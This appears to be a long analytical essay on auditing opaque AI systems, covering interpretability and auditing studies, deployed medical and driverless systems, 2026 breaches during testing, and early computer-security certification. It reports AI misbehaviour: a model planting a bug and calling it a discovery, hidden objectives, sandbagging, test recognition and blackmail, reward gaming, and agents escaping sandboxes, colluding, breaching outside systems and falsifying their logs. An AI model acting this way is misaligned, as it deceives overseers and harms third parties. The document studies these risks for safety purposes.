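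scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

and ranks the tokens by score.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens's list when the model changed its approach. "Fake" appeared as it wrote that it would add something, before its text contained any word related to deception. A reviewer who saw the list would have had an early reason to read that transcript closely.

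The lens has several blind spots:

- It ranks single tokens, so "prompt injection" comes out as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all.
- A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related.
- The lists from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some later ones either.
- The model can carry out well-practised tasks without the kind of activity that the lens detects, and a harmful habit might become well practised too.

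Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend the lens as an addition to other auditing methods and do not claim that it is sufficient alone.

### Finding faults that researchers planted

Samuel Marks and colleagues described an early experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbots' answers. Marks's team taught a language model that reward models have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

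Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

The winners therefore had access to both the training data and the parameters. Someone searching the training data may find documents about the biases without examining any activations, so the result doesn't show how much access to the parameters helped.

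Later work on the same model found clear traces of the objective in its internals. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the biases were active in every conversation with the assistant. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words even on neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the objective. But both teams already knew the objective. A reviewer who didn't would have had to notice those two words in a list that also included "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

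In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a project led from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by including models that did not have the behaviour being sought. That behaviour was sandbagging, or performing below one's ability on a test, which could hide a dangerous skill. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team of the same size had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and using probes.

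The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three innocent ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the two and a half that coin flips would have averaged. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms. The red team set out to mislead the auditors and succeeded against both black-box and white-box methods.

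The auditors' most useful step, which required training access, was to train a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question. The model then performed at its full ability. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so this was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that one auditing team and ten models, including those in a trial game, are too few to establish a detection rate.

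### White-box tools against good questions

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access would let auditors search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study a model's internals and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see documents and data from the model's development. Larger experiments have since compared some of these forms of access, and the tools that read internals have done less well than the paper's argument might suggest.

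Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and had also learned not to confess. An AI agent questioned every model, using a different tool each time, and ended each run with ten guesses about what was wrong. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded.

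The three best tools all worked without examining the target model's internals. In each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the auditing agent. The most successful tool, which had the target continue plain text without the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The rate was 53.2% when the target wrote the user's next message and 51.6% when it continued an answer the agent had begun. Without the helper model, the three methods did no better than ordinary chat.

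Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any type of model. A tool that adjusted the activations to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

White-box tools helped in some cases. With ordinary chat, the agent identified one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, but with a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8. The autoencoder's features related to AI governance, so the agent asked the model about that. Two of the outside tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

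In another case, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests. The agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have inferred more from the same features, so the success rates partly reflect the agent's skill.

The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest. The white-box tools raised the success rate on the easiest type from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on average on models with the strongest training against confession.

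The agent had no access to the training data, but the best outside tools may have worked partly by getting the models to reproduce something like it. Plain-text continuation worked especially well on models that had learned from plain documents. When the agent had one model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to discover that the model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, a behaviour that none of the white-box tools had helped it find. A reviewer with the training data could have looked for this pattern directly. Access to the data may therefore be more useful than access to the activations, though AuditBench didn't compare the two.

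### When the model explains itself

A truthful explanation from the model can make inspection unnecessary, so an experiment that ignores such explanations may overstate how much a white-box tool helps. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten facts it received. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining it.

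An AI auditor saw ten of each model's decisions and predicted others. The table shows its average accuracy with different kinds of extra evidence.

| Extra evidence | No training to explain | Trained to explain truthfully | Trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
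| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching uses derivatives, as training does, to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision, so it needs access to the model's parameters. Only derivative-based methods consistently helped when the explanation was false or missing. Zhong and colleagues found that the derivatives reflected which facts the model used, while the other white-box methods mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt.

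Relevance patching helped less as the rules became more complicated. For rules based on two facts, it raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4% in the models that had not been trained to explain. For rules based on four, it raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor. The agent tried 78 variations and gained only one or two percentage points over relevance patching.

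They also proved a limit on what any white-box tool can add. The best achievable accuracy can rise by at most

√(½ × *I*)

where *I* measures how much the tool's output reveals about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already knows. If a truthful explanation has already given away the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help. If *I* is 0.005 (in nats, a unit of information), the gain is at most five percentage points.

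### Faults that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may not resemble faults that arise by accident. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for such accidental faults. For example, Google's model Gemma 3 misstated the range of values that a short piece of code would return in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused it. Such an investigation costs one or two dollars and requires no access to the model's internals.

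The researchers then tested whether white-box tools would help an AI predict the results of such experiments. The AI read a transcript and judged whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the target model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including a sparse autoencoder, did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. This was true for both target models and all three families of AI that made the predictions.

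The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but didn't connect them. One tool produced descriptions in ordinary language, which gave the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that alter activations because these could come close to running the experiment. Their result therefore doesn't count against interventions like those in the Dallas example.

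Some tools may also have scored badly because training had damaged the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training can make a model worse at ordinary conversation and change how it reasons. They retrained 80 of the Pando models by a different method, which restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens, a white-box tool and forerunner of the Jacobian lens, tended to improve most at revealing the hidden rule where general ability recovered most.

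But narrow training can also leave unusually obvious traces in the activations, which would make the tools look better than they are. The comparisons could therefore either overstate or understate how well the tools would work on frontier models.

So far, white-box tools have not generally worked better than good black-box questioning. The case for giving auditors wider access is stronger than the case for any particular interpretability tool. Relevance patching requires access to a model's parameters, and the most useful step in the sandbagging game required permission to train the models. An auditor with full access can also ask every question an outsider can.

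### When a model recognises a test

Even good questioning gives misleading results if the model behaves differently in tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect in a well-known scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the assistant down that day and that he is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. "Fake" and "fictional" had appeared in the lens's lists while the model was still reading the early part of the prompt.

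The researchers then suppressed the activity linked to such words. The model now described the situation as a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (about 7%).

By the rule of three, 180 independent runs without blackmail would put the true rate below 1.7% with 95% confidence. After the suppression, the rate was more than four times that limit. The runs without blackmail came from a situation that the model usually treated as fictional, but a reviewer could easily have taken them as evidence about real use.

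The experiment shows that the model originally made no blackmail attempts partly because it recognised the test. A reviewer who counted only the attempts would have missed this, but the written reasoning revealed it. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. The 7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in real use, since the suppression may have had other effects.

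### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives reviewers a third source of evidence besides behaviour and activations. Anyone can read it without special tools, and sometimes it contains an explicit plan. A model is monitorable to the extent that a reader can detect misbehaviour from this text.

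A model's written reasoning doesn't always match its computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku already had a target answer to a maths problem. It worked backwards to an intermediate value that would produce the target, then presented that value as part of its calculation. Karvonen and colleagues found that the causes of many behaviours in reasoning models were hard to predict, even when the chain of thought was visible.

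Training may make a model's account of its behaviour more useful. Karvonen and colleagues used results from their earlier experiments to train models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their behaviour. The models became substantially better at this, even on kinds of prompt not in the training data. Training them to explain their behaviour freely, which would help a reviewer more, had weaker and mixed results.

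Monitorability can also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer who found the chain of thought informative in one model would therefore need to check it again in the successor.

### Whether the tools will become reliable

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should try to develop something like a medical scan for AI before systems become much more powerful. He said Anthropic aimed to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. If Anthropic succeeded, reviewers would have much less reason to fail a model for being opaque.

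Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability would not reliably find deception in advanced systems. The tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and failing to find a deceptive mechanism doesn't prove there is none. He didn't expect black-box methods to be reliable either, and favoured interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

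The experiments since then fit Nanda's view better. The best tool in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, and it didn't look inside the model. But Amodei's target date hasn't passed, and none of AuditBench, Pando and the study of natural behaviours tested the Jacobian lens. Sparse networks and shorter proofs might eventually make inspection more complete, though both have worked only at small scale. Nanda's argument also doesn't justify a reviewer relying on behaviour alone, given the evidence that models recognise tests.

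### What a clean inspection is worth

The value of a clean inspection depends on how often the method finds a fault that is there. Suppose one model in ten has a certain hidden fault, and an inspection finds it with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the probability that the fault is present is

0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9)

If the inspection finds 58% of such faults, the success rate of AuditBench's best tool, the probability falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the average for AuditBench's hardest models, the probability falls only to about 8%. The inspection would have to find about 91% of such faults to bring the probability below 1%.

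Real reviews are harder than this calculation suggests. AuditBench's agent knew there was something to find, but a reviewer of a new model doesn't know how likely a fault is. False alarms also cause trouble, as they did in the sandbagging game, because a reviewer may reject a sound model or learn to ignore warnings.

Finding a fault can be much stronger evidence than finding none. If a tool flags a possible fault, a reviewer can change the relevant prompt or activations and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. A confirmed fault is a reason to fail the model or send it back for repair, even if nobody understands the rest of the network.

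A reviewer can certify that a particular method found no sign of a particular behaviour, and report how often that method detected the behaviour in similar models where researchers had planted it. No current method lets a reviewer certify that a frontier model has no hidden objective or will behave in use as it did in tests. If regulators want to fail models that nobody can inspect well enough, they will have to decide which faults an inspection must be able to find and how often it may miss them.

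## The records of opaque systems in use

Hospitals and car companies have deployed many neural networks on the basis of tests and trials, before anyone learned to read them, and some of those systems have been in use for years. Where one did harm, the failure counts against opacity only if someone able to read the system could have prevented it.

### Medical devices and their recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts the total at 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most of these devices analyse medical images. None uses a large language model or any other generative AI, so the list covers systems with narrow, stated purposes.

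These devices have less evidence behind them than London's argument for judging systems by their results requires. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites a recent evaluation that found public reports of clinical performance studies for only half of the devices. Those reports often lacked the information a hospital would need to judge whether the results would hold for its own patients. For the other half of the devices, nobody outside the company and the regulator can see any careful testing that was done.

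*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of the 950 devices examined. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. A recall in the United States can be as minor as a software correction, so it does not necessarily mean that a device was dangerous. But the number of early recalls suggests that longer testing would have caught some of the faults before the devices reached patients.

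These figures can't show whether opacity was to blame. The FDA's list mixes neural networks with simpler methods, and a scanner that contains a network can fail because of a fault in its ordinary code or hardware. Some researchers suspect the approval route instead. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* reports that a 2021 study found that most recalls of high-risk devices were of devices that reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, where a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. But most devices take that route, so 510(k) devices would account for most recalls even if they were no worse than the rest.

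### A randomised trial of breast screening

The evidence on AI in breast screening is far better. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and also helped them detect cancers.

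Earlier analyses, which ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises, found that the AI group needed 44% less reading by radiologists and had 29% more cancers detected by screening. Those results did not show whether the faster method missed dangerous tumours. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) answered this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by counting interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

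HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, which overstates the evidence. The rates correspond to about 82 women with AI and 93 without, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 11. The data are consistent with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial concluded only that AI support was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin the researchers had chosen in advance.

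The AI's advantage was clearer on other measures. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with it and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The 29% increase in detections means that screening found cancer in roughly 76 more women, yet interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the other tumours would presumably have become dangerous later, but some might never have done any harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Telling the two apart will take longer follow-up.

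Even with that doubt, MASAI is a serious objection to failing every opaque system. A health service that refused the software because nobody could inspect it would have kept a method that missed more cancers and needed almost 80% more reading time from radiologists, who are in short supply. Outside evidence made up for the missing inspection here, but only on a single, measurable task of the kind London had in mind. At least one radiologist also read every scan, so the trial would not support letting the software work alone.

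### A simple model that failed behind closed doors

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment raises mortality by 4%. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released a model that scans those records and warns staff about patients at risk. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

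*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the main results. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking, while Epic's own documents gave scores between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert level the hospital used, it caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis. About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of these, missed 44, and raised 159 false alarms.

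The Epic Sepsis Model, often cited as a case of black-box AI going wrong, was a form of logistic regression, which Rudin would call interpretable. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the researchers worried that the model was opaque because it was proprietary. Epic could have removed that opacity by publishing the weights.

Publication might well have helped. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that using antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to the poor results. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders partly repeats what the doctor has just decided. A clinician reading the list of weights could have spotted this, as Caruana's team spotted the asthma term. The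 weights would not have shown another suspected cause, the definition of sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients. A reviewer would have needed the model's documentation, or a test with a better definition, to find this.

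Epic's second version, released in 2022, is harder to read. It adds up the outputs of a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The 2026 study compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new one did better on every measure at every site. Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients, so the more complicated form may have contributed little to the gain. Still, a reviewer who chose the version with the more readable formula would have chosen the one that missed more patients.

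The new version's results are also unimpressive. When it was set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of its alarms were false, depending on the hospital. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Neither fact has much to do with whether anyone could inspect the model. Hospitals had installed the first version without testing it on their own patients, and many kept using it after the Michigan study had tested it.

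### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes the fullest record of any opaque system on public roads. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers over the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
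|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo produced this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash data come from reports that the federal road-safety regulator requires, and Waymo lists the report numbers so that other researchers can repeat the work. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied similar methods to 56.7 million miles of driving.

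The human baseline requires more judgement. Waymo starts from police records for passenger vehicles in the same cities, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. Waymo doesn't make this correction to the human figure for serious injuries, which probably makes its advantage look smaller than it is. However, its own count of serious crashes may be too low, because it counts a crash as serious only when it has a police report saying so, and leaves the severity "unknown" if it can't get one in time.

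The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be roughly 85% to 99%, assuming the human figure is right. In the first section's comparison, *H*(alternative) is 58 serious crashes and *H*(known) is 3. Someone who wanted to keep these cars off the road on safety grounds would have to believe that undiscovered faults will cause more than 55 additional serious crashes over the same distance. That is possible, since one bad software update could reach every car in the fleet, but after 271 million miles the claim needs some evidence.

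Waymo's record is less conclusive on deaths. RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the national rate, and Waymo has only recently come close to that distance. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, where Waymo's record provides little evidence. Waymo drove its miles with a series of software versions, on a system that combines neural networks with detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and ordinary code. Its record shows that a partly opaque system can be safe when engineers have built a good deal around the neural networks.

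Cruise, a rival company then owned by General Motors, fared worse. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just struck, and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers traced the dragging to software that had misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. They could find the fault once they knew where to look, so opacity did not stop them from repairing it. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. The reliability of a company's records about itself depends on the company's honesty, which is one reason for mandatory reporting.

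### Breaches during testing in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model the company never intended to release. The models were taking a cybersecurity test on machines that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet, and they got out by exploiting flaws in software the machines shared.

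*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. It found that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) had exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could get a passing score anyway.

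Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but they did have a connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test.

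None of these incidents was the failure of a system that had passed review. The developers had switched off many of the protections in customers' versions to measure what the models could do. The incidents still matter here because people who oppose barring opaque systems usually propose thorough testing instead, and in these cases the testing caused the harm.

If someone had checked the connection, all three of Anthropic's incidents would have been impossible, even with the models just as opaque. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about which systems were part of the exercise would probably have been enough to prevent them. It calls the episode closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That description serves the company's interests, but it also fits the facts the company gives.

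Containment was harder for OpenAI because its models used flaws that the software's makers did not know about. But the company had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, and the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, all of which people could notice without reading the models' parameters.

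Better inspection of the models' written reasoning might have helped. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read this reasoning for many models in training, but had not turned them on for these tests. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight before going back over the transcripts. The estimate also covers only the monitoring of text that anyone can read. Neither company claims that a tool for examining activations would have given a warning, and no published test has tried one on these models.

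Inspecting the parameters could not have revealed an open internet connection, but it might have revealed how each model would behave on finding one. Anthropic's three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. It would improve safety if a reviewer could detect such a tendency in a network before anyone ran it. At present the only known way to detect it is to put the model in a similar situation, preferably with the connection closed.

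OpenAI regards its incident as a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Outsiders can't yet confirm how the two contributed. Under the agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover the causes in training or the effectiveness of the safeguards. In an earlier post, METR had called for wider investigations that would also try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says this could take weeks or months.

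### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. London gives the example of aspirin. Surgeons have also used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about how they work. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970 on the evidence that it helped, though its mechanism is still unsettled. If a regulator can approve a pill based on trials, it seems inconsistent to require more than trials to approve a neural network.

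The comparison depends on things that stay the same after the trial. A factory makes the same molecule in every batch. The label specifies the dose and the intended patients. Doctors may prescribe the drug for others, but they know they are going beyond the evidence. The molecule also acts on the body the same way inside and outside a trial.

A network that reads mammograms comes close to meeting these conditions. Its parameters can stay frozen, it receives one kind of input, and the hospital decides whose scans it processes. But even narrow models work less consistently across places than drugs do. In the 2026 study, catching 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's model required alarm thresholds ranging from 14 in one health system to 37 in another. A drug whose effective dose varied that much between cities would need a new trial in each. Wong and colleagues recommend roughly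 the same for the model when they tell hospitals to validate it locally.

Very little about how a general-purpose model is used stays fixed. The closest equivalents to a drug's dose are how long the model may work on a problem and which tools it can use, and users choose both. OpenAI found that the July incident came mainly from agents that had used an extremely large amount of reasoning. It also found in tests that the rate at which a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around it could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A reviewer who tested only that version would have had good evidence about ChatGPT but very little about the same model in another setting.

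A model's uses also don't form a defined population. The same model may help with a tax return and run a company's servers, and no trial could sample every use in proportion. A model can also behave differently because it recognises the trial, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario. Models can affect one another too, as the agents in the July attack did. Drugs also interact, but doctors can list the common combinations, and a drug can't recruit several hundred others as an agent can.

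A developer could restore some of the missing conditions by freezing a model, limiting its tools and running time, and selling it for one purpose. Reviewers could then judge the product much as they judge a diagnostic device, but these restrictions would remove most of what makes a general-purpose model useful.

Medicine's record also gives some support to people who want to understand mechanisms. The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Some pharmacologists had already suspected such a danger, because drugs of that class suppress a substance that helps prevent clots. It took a trial to show how large the risk was, but their theory gave researchers a specific danger to look for while millions of people were taking the drug.

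### Failures that leave no record

All of these records omit failures that nobody noticed or reported. The FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers have to report the problems they learn about, but someone must first connect the harm with the device. If software overlooks a small tumour, the patient may learn of the tumour a year later, and her doctor may have no reason to suspect the software. The MASAI researchers could count such cases only because they followed every woman in both groups.

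Records of computer systems have the same gap. Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had contacted two of them by the time it published, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to search. Other developers may have had similar incidents and not looked for them.

The logs can be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The cases they found were small, obvious trials of the technique, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. There was also so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

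Finding out whether opacity causes failures would require comparing opaque and readable systems doing the same job in the same places, which hardly anyone has done. MASAI compared radiologists with and without software, and Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. Epic's two versions come closest to the needed comparison. The more complex model performed better, but too much else changed to say why. The 2026 incidents have no comparison group. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a reviewer can't use that rate to estimate how often a customer's model would do such a thing, because the test runs lacked the usual protections and most gave the model no real target to find.

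A good record is weakest as evidence about rare disasters, because the rarer the disaster, the more uneventful cases it takes to rule it out, and the number grows quickly. The evidence is weaker still when the system keeps changing. Anthropic had been running cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025, and the earliest breach its review found dates from April 2026. The tests before then, which had no known breach, used models less capable than the ones that followed.

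## Earlier reviews that required software small enough to analyse

Reviewers of ordinary software have also had to judge the risk of rare disasters without waiting for a long operating record. In military computing and nuclear power, some decided that testing was not enough and that people had to be able to analyse a critical program completely. Engineers had written every line of these programs, so the reviewers were objecting to size and complexity rather than to learned behaviour.

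### A guard small enough to check

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computer. A hostile user might write a program to take control of the operating system (the software that runs the machine) and read secret files. Specialists known as tiger teams were already attacking such systems to look for flaws, and no known team had failed to break in. James Anderson, a consultant who studied the problem for the Air Force with a panel of experts, doubted that these attacks could ever show a system to be secure. He pointed out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that if a team fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown.

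The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism had to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every request goes through it.
3. It is "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and people can be sure that these are complete.

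Anderson argued that unless the mechanism is small enough to analyse, nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, so there is no basis for certifying the system.

Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, explains the idea by imagining an office. Clerks with different clearances work in separate rooms, and folders sit in separate vaults by level of secrecy. A guard in the hallway lets clerks take folders only from vaults at or below their own clearance, and put folders only into vaults at or above it, so secret information never ends up in a less secret vault. Nobody has to trust the clerks or understand their work, as long as the guard does his job correctly and the walls are solid, since a door between two rooms would let clerks avoid him.

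Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program within its own part of the memory, but GCOS III suspended that check when it did jobs for the program, so some requests avoided the guard. If all of GCOS III counted as the guard, the guard was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too long for anyone to analyse completely. Attackers had also broken into GCOS III several times. Anderson concluded that nobody could certify it for users who wrote their own programs. But he thought a similar machine could safely answer questions from a database if users could do nothing else with it and everyone who had built and maintained the software was trustworthy.

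### The Orange Book's classes

The US Department of Defense (DoD) turned these ideas into a grading scheme, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, called the Orange Book after its cover. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that he helped write it as chief scientist of the department's Computer Security Center. The center published it in August 1983, and a revised version became a department-wide standard in December 1985. The table lists the classes, with the examples the writers had in mind in their first draft.

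| Class | Main requirement | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for systems that failed to reach a higher class) | None |
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | UNIX |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does | RACF, an IBM add-on |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces the labels | GCOS with added security |
| B2 | The design is well structured and follows a model of the security rules | Multics |
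| B3 | Security code is separate from everything else | A redesigned Multics |
| A1 | Engineers have formally verified the design | Honeywell's SCOMP and three others |

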